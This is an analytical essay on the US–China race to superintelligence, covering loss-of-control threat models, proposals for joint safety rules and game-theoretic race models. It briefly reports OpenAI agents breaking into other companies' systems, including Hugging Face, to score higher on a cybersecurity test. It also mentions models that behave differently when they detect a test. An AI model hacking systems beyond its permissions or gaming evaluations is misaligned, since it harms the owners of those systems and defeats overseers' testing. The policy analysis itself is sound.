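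The US Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, tended to give the highest estimates of Soviet strength, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave lower ones. Well-informed officials can evidently overstate a rival's strength many times over, and their errors can favor their own budgets. Such errors can also have lasting effects. The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more than 1,500 intercontinental missiles. How far the American build-up caused the Soviet one remains disputed.

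The analogy does not show that Chinese AI is a bluff. Anyone can download and test China's open-weight models, whereas Americans in 1955 could not inspect a Soviet bomber. Intelligence agencies also underestimate rivals. In 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

Outsiders cannot easily see how capable China's unreleased models are or what its leaders intend. Aerial photographs eventually corrected both of the 1950s estimates, but they would reveal little about either of these. As Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so an exaggerated estimate might last longer.

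### Three dangers that feed one another

In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers: China could win, the race could lead to war, or people could lose control of the system the winner built.

Each danger makes the others worse. Fear of losing gives both countries a reason to skip safety work. The paper quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. The same fear could tempt a country to attack its rival's data centres before the rival gained a decisive advantage. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a likely place for a conflict between the two countries to start. Racing also encourages secrecy, which hampers joint safety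 research. In a crisis, armed forces short of time might delegate decisions to AI, perhaps even those about nuclear weapons.

Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it, but they are also unlikely to guard against losing control of it. Convincing them that it is possible could make them more careful with their own systems, but it could also make them more afraid of their rival's.

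Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the danger of misaligned AI was a reason to race. He recommended that the United States build a healthy lead so that it could use some of that time to work on alignment at the critical moment. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the plan succeeded, and that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. They also doubt that Washington would use its lead this way, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. Their doubt is hard to dismiss, because a lead helps safety only if the leader is willing to give some of it up, and Trump has rejected calls to slow down.

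Someone who favours racing can still point out that slowing down increases the risk of losing if China carries on, even though it should reduce the risks of war and loss of control. Rendall and colleagues reply that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They do not estimate the trade-off, but an example illustrates it. Suppose that racing cut the chance of Chinese dominance from 20% to 10% but raised the chance of losing control from 5% to 10%. Leaving war aside, racing would make sense only if Chinese dominance were more than half as bad as a permanent loss of human control.

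Nobody knows the real numbers. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that year and concluded that it was hard to justify great confidence either way.

Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States pursue safety work on its own as well as with other countries. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share its safety discoveries. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Most of the race argument does not apply to this proposal, because a technique that prevents accidents in China also protects Americans. However, methods that make a model more obedient can also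 make it more useful, so sharing some safety discoveries would help China compete.

### First to a system that nobody controls

Arbel and Tokson describe building superintelligence before anyone can align it as "a race toward a brick wall". On this view, a country gains nothing by being first, because a powerful system benefits only those who can direct it. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call the race self-defeating because the assumptions that make it attractive also imply that it is dangerous. A system able to overwhelm China's armed forces might also be able to overwhelm its American operators.

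Amadori and colleagues identify the point on which the two sides part. What they call the dominance doctrine holds that the first country to build superintelligence could neutralise every rival. The extinction doctrine largely agrees about how fast AI will develop and how powerful it will become, but expects people to lose control of it. The possible outcomes look like this:

| | United States builds it first | China builds it first |
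|---|---|---|
| Builder keeps control | American dominance | Chinese dominance |
| Builder loses control | Disaster for both | Disaster for both |

Winning the race is worthless only if the winner is certain to lose control of its AI. If the winner had a 90% chance of keeping control, winning would retain most of its value but carry a 10% chance of disaster.

Who builds advanced AI may also affect the chance of keeping it under control. If an American developer would be more careful than a Chinese one, safety is a reason to want the American developer to build it first. But that reason disappears if the American developer has to abandon its caution to win, and it reverses if the Chinese developer is more careful.

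A more fatalistic reply is that China would build the system anyway, so American restraint would only delay the disaster. The delay would be valuable mainly if researchers used it to learn how to control such systems.

Amadori and colleagues also describe a replacement doctrine, the view that AI will take over much human work without giving any country overwhelming power or threatening human survival. People who hold this view have no reason to fear what either row of the table describes, so they can judge AI rules by ordinary costs and benefits, as Arbel and Tokson recommend.

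The brick-wall argument supports a fairly short list of rules, such as testing the most advanced models and stopping a training run that looks dangerous. Privacy and antitrust laws need a separate justification. The argument also does not require the United States to give up its technological lead because, according to *The Manhattan Trap*, a country can pursue a general advantage without racing to superintelligence. Washington could restrict chip exports and encourage hospitals and factories to use AI, while requiring developers to show that they can control a more powerful model before they train it.

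## The case for agreeing minimum rules with China, and the doubts about it

A rule that developers must prove they can control an AI system before training it would be easier to defend in Washington if Chinese developers had to meet it too. Many people agree with the race argument that a developer who slows down alone may fall behind for no benefit, and they therefore want baseline rules that apply in both countries.

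Game theorists call the underlying problem a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by pressing ahead, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the idea to AI companies in July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems, including those of the model-hosting site Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". He had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, in which leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

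At least one Chinese researcher describes the same pressure. Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) quotes Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who expects AI to surpass his work within a year. He wrote that if he obstructed it, other companies' models "would develop all the same".

Liu was thinking of companies, and a deal between governments would not remove competition between companies in the same country. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) observes that Silicon Valley's leaders say they cannot stop because of China, although the strongest pressure on them seems to come from one another. Each government would therefore have to apply the agreed rule to all its own developers.

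### Proposals for talks and rules

*Want AI Regulation?*, by Laiq, a fellow at New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argues for signing a deal with China before regulating at home. It compares the present to a nuclear build-up in which private laboratories compete to make weapons without any rules. Nuclear history supports the need for limits better than it supports reaching an international deal first. Congress put American nuclear technology under government control in 1946, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit their missiles until 1972.

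In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US–China AI dialogue cover next?", 2026), Abiri, who also defends unilateral rules, calls the incident channel a good first step but notes that it operates only after something has gone wrong. He argues that the natural next topic for the two governments is what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. He adds that an idea that has already become American policy stands in the way.

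Abiri wants the two governments to discuss requirements for developers, and the official agenda comes close to this. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But governments can exchange practices without requiring any developer to follow them.

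Speakers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposed smaller steps on 6 October. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper China Daily, describes a plan for "selective sharing" from Kyle Chan of Brookings. The two governments would begin by sharing limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and negotiate later over what each must disclose. Chan considered official talks essential because Chinese participants need approval from the top. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggested technical exchanges on testing for loss of control, including how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test.

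Asked whether arms control was a suitable framework at this stage, James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said "the short answer is no." He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need, and he thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. The Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank, also expected no treaty from the September talks, but wanted the two sides to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development.

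### Amodei's case for pacing

Dario Amodei moved towards international coordination during 2026. Earlier in the year he had written that he could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian countries to stop. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* interprets his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, as a call for an alliance of democracies that would use export controls to separate itself from autocracies.

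In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei thought that the steps need not happen strictly in order and that some would be much harder than others.

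Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The OpenAI agents' attack had also persuaded him that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could do catastrophic damage. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

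Competition with China limits how much time the United States can gain by slowing AI development on its own. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over developers associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He warned that if they slowed by more, those developers could pull ahead, take the safety risks that American companies were avoiding, and give China the means to dominate democracies militarily.

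Bessent estimated in April that the US lead was three to six months, well short of a year or two, so Amodei's plan needs a longer lead, Chinese restraint, or both. Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead.

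Xiang has identified a real difficulty. An agreement that slows both countries still benefits China if it prevents a catastrophe, but Chinese leaders have less reason to sign if they expect the United States to use the time to get further ahead. Amodei would have to answer that the United States could not slow down without the controls.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again supported coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". It also outlined federal legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. Companies would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. None of these rules requires China's agreement, and Anthropic has already delayed training its next model. But Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

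Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this leaves too much to domestic action. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an international deal. The disagreement is largely about how long alignment research will take. If it takes a few months, the United States could use part of its lead for safety work, but if it takes a decade, China has to be involved.

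### Three designs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research while keeping today's safe applications. Because the parties distrust one another, verification is central to the design. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes using trade negotiations to reach an agreement that no country may develop unsafe AI. Negotiators would have to define "unsafe" in terms inspectors could measure.

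A treaty is the only one of the three designs that commits both governments to each other, which matters most for restraints that require a large sacrifice, such as a halt to training. It is also slow, and a country that waits for one has no protection in the meantime. Lifland's proposal avoids this problem by having the United States stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

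**A conditional domestic rule.** Congress could pass a testing requirement that takes effect only once China has adopted a comparable one. This would answer the race argument, because American developers would not face the requirement unless their Chinese rivals faced a similar one. It would also show Beijing what the United States was offering. However, someone would have to decide whether a Chinese rule was comparable, and a president who disliked the law could keep it from taking effect by declining to find that it was.

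Climate policy offers a precedent. In 2007 European leaders committed the European Union to cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 20% by 2020, and offered 30% if other developed countries made comparable cuts. The EU never judged that they had done enough, so the 30% target did not take effect, but the 20% target still applied. An American law could have the same structure, with incident reporting required at once and a longer waiting period that depended on China.

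In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes parallel national rules. Each government would reduce AI risks at home for its own security, whatever the other did. The two would meet to share information about emerging threats and testing methods, and a binding agreement would be welcome but not essential. Sheehan would share safety techniques even if they gave the other side some benefit. For example, he would want adversaries to adopt a method that made models 25% safer but only 2% more capable.

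This design requires the least diplomacy and no trust, because neither country relies on the other's promise. But that independence also limits what it can achieve. Each government may require tests for biological weapons because it fears terrorists, but neither is likely to halt its best developers for years on the chance that the other will do the same. Sheehan concedes that parallel action may not be enough.

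### Reasons to doubt a deal

Senator Banks's warning that China will "lie, steal, and cheat" has some basis in its record. In September 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. By late 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency was saying that China had broken the agreement. In January 2020 China promised to buy $200 billion of American goods and services above 2017 levels over two years. It bought none of the extra, though the pandemic disrupted trade. Customs figures made the shortfall easy to see, so detecting a breach is not enough if it has no consequences.

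China has also corrected a breach of an international agreement. After 2012, atmospheric scientists noticed rising emissions of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas whose production the Montreal Protocol had banned, and traced much of the increase to eastern China. The government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Outsiders could measure that breach without China's permission, and Beijing had little to gain from protecting the factories, but both conditions may be absent for rules on frontier AI models.

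Lewis's point about missing data also applies to American companies, which keep their methods and unreleased models secret too. Sheehan replies that talks can still be informative. American officials need not believe a Chinese counterpart who claims to take a risk seriously, but detailed discussion often shows whether the other side has thought about it. That helps Washington judge how competent Chinese regulators are, but it cannot rule out a hidden training run.

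Even Amodei, who wants coordination, treats verifying compliance as a serious obstacle. A simple calculation shows how much the difficulty depends on the rule. If inspectors would catch a breach with probability *p*, cheating pays when

(1 − *p*) × gain from cheating undetected > *p* × loss from being caught.

If the gain from cheating were ten times the loss from being caught, inspectors would need to catch more than about 91% of breaches to deter it. If the gain were half the loss, catching a third would be enough. A developer who skips a two-month safety test gains about two months. A government that secretly built superintelligence while its rival observed an agreed halt might, on the dominance doctrine's assumptions, gain lasting supremacy. The strictest rules therefore need the best verification. Amodo argues that technical tools for checking compliance would let both countries pace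 development without naive trust, as similar tools did for nuclear agreements.

Some writers doubt that China wants a deal at all. The economics writer Noah Smith supports taking AI risk seriously, but writes in the subtitle of *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) that "we need to make CHINA properly scared". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump's view that winning matters most. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to refuse any deal that would leave it permanently in second place. He recommends that Washington threaten "throttling" to push China towards a deal that binds both sides.

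The success of such a threat would depend on what Washington demanded. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* cites the political scientist William Norris, who holds that economic pressure works when the target needs the product more than the sender needs the sale, cannot easily buy it elsewhere, and can tolerate the concession. Chips may meet the first two conditions while China cannot make enough of its own. China could probably tolerate pre-release testing, but it would not accept permanent inferiority, because economic pain does not make a state give up an interest it considers existential.

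The US and China also have a commercial incentive to agree on common safety rules. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* warns that, without security guarantees, each country will shut out the other's models. Common rules could preserve access that businesses in both countries value. Many American start-ups, for example, use Chinese open-weight models.

Sheehan fears a different kind of bargaining, in which China offers safety measures in return for looser chip controls. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Sheehan argues that a government making a half-hearted concession will not do the sustained work that safety requires, and says the United States should walk away if looser controls are all China wants. His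 approach conflicts with Salib's, because Washington cannot keep chips out of the talks and also use them as a threat. Keeping them out suits an exchange of testing methods, but a demand for restraint that involves real sacrifice would need something to offer or withhold.

Waiting for a deal can also become an excuse for doing nothing. If Congress took Laiq's title literally and refused to regulate before Beijing signed, China could block American safety law by prolonging the talks. American companies that dislike regulation would have reason to hope the talks never end. Sheehan and Lifland disagree about how much restraint is necessary, but both want the United States to act before China agrees to anything. A supporter of baseline rules can accept this for measures that would reduce the American lead only slightly, and demand reciprocity only for those that would reduce it substantially.

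### Where the three positions part

In 2023 Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* reduced the debate to two variables: how regulation affects innovation, and whether the United States was on course to keep its lead. It judged the lead large enough to allow guardrails. Progress since then and the prospect of a deal have added to the list. People who would hold off, regulate alone or seek common rules disagree mainly about these questions:

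- How many weeks or months would a particular rule cost American developers?
- How far ahead is the United States in building models, in using them and in military power?
- Would a lead of that size give either country a decisive and lasting advantage?
- How likely are serious accidents, misuse or loss of control without the rule, and how much would it reduce those risks?
- What will China require of its own developers without an agreement, and does American policy affect that?
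- Could each country detect a breach early enough to respond before the cheater gained a decisive advantage?

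## When "someone else will do it anyway" is a good reason

The race argument is a national version of a common excuse. Someone admits that a thing would be better left undone but says somebody else will do it anyway. If the outcome is the same either way, refusing seems only to give the rewards to a rival.

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks his country should not do this research, but says, truthfully, that another qualified applicant would take the job if he refused. Glover takes this argument seriously because he thinks consequences largely decide what is right. He is also troubled by how much it would excuse, since someone is nearly always willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer.

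Glover separates this excuse from the claim that one contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred villagers are each eating a bowl of a hundred beans when a hundred bandits raid the village. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch and does obvious harm. A week later, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, although no villager can notice the harm done by any one bandit. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for their share of the total, even if that share is too small to detect.

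He makes an exception for all-or-nothing outcomes. If a candidate wins by a thousand votes, a supporter who stayed at home did not affect the result. The chance of an AI disaster is more like the beans, because it can rise or fall by small amounts. So a country cannot dismiss its own contribution just because most of the risk comes from elsewhere.

The excuse about replacement is harder to answer, since the scientist's refusal might not change the weapons programme. Glover replies that this argument usually overlooks the other effects of refusing. The scientist could do useful research elsewhere, which his replacement might never have done. His refusal might also lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues, and it would let him campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Some of these effects reinforce themselves, as in a run on a currency, where each sale makes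 other holders keener to sell. But Glover admits that these side effects will not always be decisive. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offer may have good reason to accept.

### How complete the replacement has to be

Suppose an American company is considering whether to release a model that has a 2% chance of enabling a catastrophe with a million deaths. If it holds back, there is an 80% chance that a rival will release an equally dangerous model. Holding back lowers the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1.6%, which saves 4,000 lives on average. In general,

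effect of refusing = expected harm × (1 − chance of replacement).

The effect of holding back disappears only if an equally harmful replacement is certain. If replacement is 99% likely, holding back would still save 200 lives on average. That may be too few to justify an enormous sacrifice, so "someone else will do it anyway" can be a good reason even when replacement isn't certain. But anyone who gives this reason has to compare the remaining effect with the sacrifice. Holding back also has an effect if the replacement comes later, because people can use the delay to repair software, prepare vaccines or learn how to control the system.

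Glover's weapons laboratory has one post to fill, so a scientist who takes it replaces another who would have. China is building its models whatever the United States does, so a reckless American developer would usually be an additional danger, not a replacement for a reckless Chinese one. A Chinese company also cannot step in where a state's product rules cover foreign sellers. One developer comes closest to fully replacing another when either could endanger the whole world alone, for example by publishing an open-weight model that helps terrorists make a virus.

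People who make the race argument often claim that the replacement would be worse, which is a positive reason to act first. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which the United States believes that, if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 90% chance of controlling it and a 10% chance of losing control in a way that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. A government that reasons this way will build to avoid the larger risk, even though replacement is only 20% likely.

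The example depends heavily on treating Chinese dominance as equally bad as human extinction. Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, and an American system would prevent a Chinese one. Building is then the better choice only if dominance is more than about 44% as bad as extinction.

### Responsibility for what others would have done

Some philosophers think that an act can be wrong even if it changes nothing, for example because it is unfair. Glover sees unfairness when a man stops pushing a stalled car, because the others must push harder, but not when a voter skips an election that his party will win, because that burdens nobody. Lecture notes from Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) reply that failing to do one's part can be unfair whether or not it burdens anyone.

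In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit held that both act wrongly, because together they kill him. Two governments could be in a similar position if each drops its safety rules because the other would do so anyway. Each might be right that its own restraint would not have prevented a disaster they caused together. This argument supports seeking a joint arrangement more strongly than it supports unilateral restraint, which would still not save anyone.

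Glover also considers a principle from the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that evil may triumph, but not with my help. He admires people who live by it but doubts that it is a good guide to action, because it can put a person's moral purity above other people's welfare. A government that exposed its citizens to foreign domination to keep its conduct pure would invite the same criticism.

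### One game, three sets of beliefs

The chance of replacement depends on what the rival does, and the rival is asking the same question about the United States. A simple game makes this explicit. The United States and China each decide whether to keep safety rules for their AI developers or drop them. Each state's payoff is

*g* × (relative position) − (chance of disaster) × *D*.

A state's relative position is 1 if only it drops its rules, −1 if only its rival does, and 0 if both make the same choice. *g* is the value of getting ahead, and *D* is the loss from a disaster, which hits both states. All the numbers below are invented. The American payoff comes first in each table.

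In the first example, *g* = 10 and *D* = 50. The chance of disaster is 5% if both states have rules, 15% if one drops them and 30% if both do.

| | China keeps rules | China drops rules |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps rules** | −2.5, −2.5 | −17.5, 2.5 |
| **US drops rules** | 2.5, −17.5 | −15, −15 |

If China keeps its rules, the United States gets 2.5 by dropping its own and −2.5 by keeping them. If China drops its rules, the United States gets −15 by dropping its own and −17.5 by keeping them. Dropping rules is better in both cases, and China faces the same payoffs, so both end up at −15 when they could have had −2.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs match the views of people who think that AI could do great damage but value a lead highly enough to accept some extra risk. If they are right about the numbers, the race argument against unilateral rules is correct, and both countries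 have a great deal to gain from a binding agreement.

Now let *D* be 80 and the chances 5%, 25% and 30%.

| | China keeps rules | China drops rules |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps rules** | −4, −4 | −30, −10 |
| **US drops rules** | −10, −30 | −24, −24 |

Each state now wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag. Most of the danger arises when one state abandons caution, and a second careless state adds only five percentage points to the risk. Someone who fears that any reckless project could lose control of a superintelligence believes roughly this. Neither state gains by cheating while the other keeps its rules, but each has to be confident that the other will keep them.

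With these payoffs, a state should keep its rules if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other will keep theirs. Being left behind might be worse than the table assumes. If the loss were 20 instead of 10, the state would need to be about 73% confident. Better ways of checking what a rival is doing therefore help most in a stag hunt.

Finally, let *D* be 200 and return to chances of 5%, 15% and 30%.

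| | China keeps rules | China drops rules |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps rules** | −10, −10 | −40, −20 |
| **US drops rules** | −20, −40 | −60, −60 |

Keeping rules is now best whatever the rival does. If China drops its rules, the United States is worse off, but it would be even worse off if it dropped its own rules too. These payoffs fit the view that a disaster would be twenty times as bad as a lead is good, and that every careless state adds substantially to the danger. Abiri's advice on the deregulation race, that "the only way to win this game is not to play", is sound for a country with these payoffs but not for one in the prisoner's dilemma.

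A single comparison produces all three results. A state gains by dropping its rules if

*g* > (increase in the chance of disaster from its own decision) × *D*.

The size of the disaster is therefore not enough to justify regulating alone. If one careless state were exactly as dangerous as two, a state whose rival had already dropped its rules could drop its own without adding risk, and would avoid falling behind. No value of *D* would make keeping its rules the better choice. "Someone else will do it anyway" is then a good reason to drop them, at least for a state concerned only with its own payoff.

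The numbers can also produce a game of chicken. With *D* at 80 and chances of 5%, 15% and 30%, each state wants to drop its rules only if the other keeps them. A government in that position might announce that nothing will make it regulate, hoping that its more cautious rival will regulate instead.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the best-known formal model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

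A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability μ determines how much skipping precautions can help a team win. When μ is large, teams usually differ so much in ability that skipping precautions seldom changes the winner. When μ is close to zero, the only stable outcome is for nobody to take any precautions.

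The paper solves the model for three states of knowledge. With *e* = 1 and μ = 2, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any team's capability, even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows every team's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When nobody knows any team's capability, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a limit of 1, so doubling the number of teams can halve the safety level. A team in a crowded race will probably lose, so lowering its own safety level is less risky for it. But more teams can reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3%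 to about 1.3%.

More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues find that complete ignorance of capabilities is never more dangerous than either kind of knowledge. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*. At maximum enmity, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so runs a 70% risk of disaster, while a leader who is a full point ahead takes every precaution. Close races are therefore very dangerous when everyone knows the capabilities.

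This is a reason to be cautious about publishing detailed comparisons of American and Chinese AI models, although the paper notes that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. The finding concerns capabilities, so it is not an argument against sharing safety methods. The paper's model also gives some support to both sides of the American debate, because the leader can be careful when its lead is large but is under pressure to be reckless when the lead is small.

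Reducing enmity between teams lowers the risk in every version of the model. With five uninformed teams and μ = 2, halving enmity (*e*) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. The paper suggests reducing enmity by sharing discoveries, agreeing on aims or merging projects.

Some of the danger follows from the paper's assumptions that no team can decline to race and that a disaster is never worse than the victory of a hated rival. A government that considered human extinction much worse than a Chinese victory would take more precautions than these teams do.

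### Later models

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes both assumptions. In its model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of losing control, a figure based loosely on surveys of researchers. The model sets the value of a safe win at 1 and allows the harm from losing control to be any multiple of that.

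Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and the outcome depends closely on capability. Under the paper's formulas, a race is the only stable outcome if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. At ratios between 1.6 and about 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each would pause whatever the other did. Doubling the uncertainty about what superintelligence requires lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the race.

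The model's result changes when one state has a clear lead. The leader may pause even if its rival does not, since it will probably still win and would prefer to win safely. The state that is behind may race, because cutting corners on safety is its best chance of catching up. This supports the premise that China, if it is behind, might not copy American restraint, but not the conclusion that the United States should race, because the leader in this case does better by pausing.

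Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. As evidence, they cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the creation of government safety institutes. The evidence about governments is weaker than the evidence about the public, since Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, derive a simpler test. Two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to build artificial general intelligence gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both pay a cost *c* if either accelerates. A country that develops normally while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. The countries are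 in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

For example, if coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40 and *x* is 0.3, the left side equals 12. If the harm from the shared risk is greater than 12, normal development by both countries becomes stable.

In this model, holding back alone is never the best choice, because both countries face the full danger as soon as one accelerates. This conclusion depends on assuming complete replacement, meaning that a second accelerating country adds no further danger. Evidence that two reckless projects are more dangerous than one would weaken it.

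A 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, makes the same assumption but calculates the risk at which a mutual pause becomes stable. If winning safely is worth *W* and a disaster costs *D*, neither side gains by building alone once the chance of disaster exceeds

*W* / (*W* + *D*).

The threshold is 50% if a disaster is only as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay responds to Hunter Ash, who wrote that deterrence could not work unless the chance of doom was well above 50%. Ash argued that a country can fire back under nuclear attack but cannot retaliate after a rival secretly builds an aligned superintelligence. The essay correctly replies that the formula does not include how bad losing would be, but this does affect how much trust a state needs before it pauses, as the stag hunt above illustrates.

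One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objected that, for someone who hoped to use superintelligence to shape the whole future, the benefit of winning might equal or exceed the harm of a disaster. A leader might also hope to escape death from old age. Such people could rationally accept risks that most citizens would refuse. But another exchange in the essay's comments suggested that if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster, a second project would add danger, and each side might do best to pause even if the other did not.

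*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. It assigns each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, that state gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The threshold is low because the paper makes mutual restraint ten times as valuable as mutual racing. It justifies that gap by citing the dangers of war, loss of control and concentrated power at home, so the payoffs describe leaders' choice only if they believe in these dangers.

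Abraham and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Trager's work with Nicholas Emery-Xu and Andrew Park as showing that changing what rivals know can promote cooperation. They cite a model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager for a similar result about the cost of computing power. Roussel and colleagues agree with Emery-Xu, Park and Trager that restraint becomes easier as the winner's advantage shrinks. A government could therefore make a race safer by promising to share the benefits of winning, if its rival believed the promise.

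Cooperation can also depend on how close general intelligence seems. In a repeated game, each country can keep its rules for as long as the other does and threaten to drop them permanently after a breach. Abraham and colleagues find that this threat works best when general intelligence is unlikely to arrive in any given round and both countries do better in the meantime by being cautious than by accelerating. The threat weakens as general intelligence seems closer, because there may be no later round in which to punish a breach. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that accumulate during the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

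### What the models leave out

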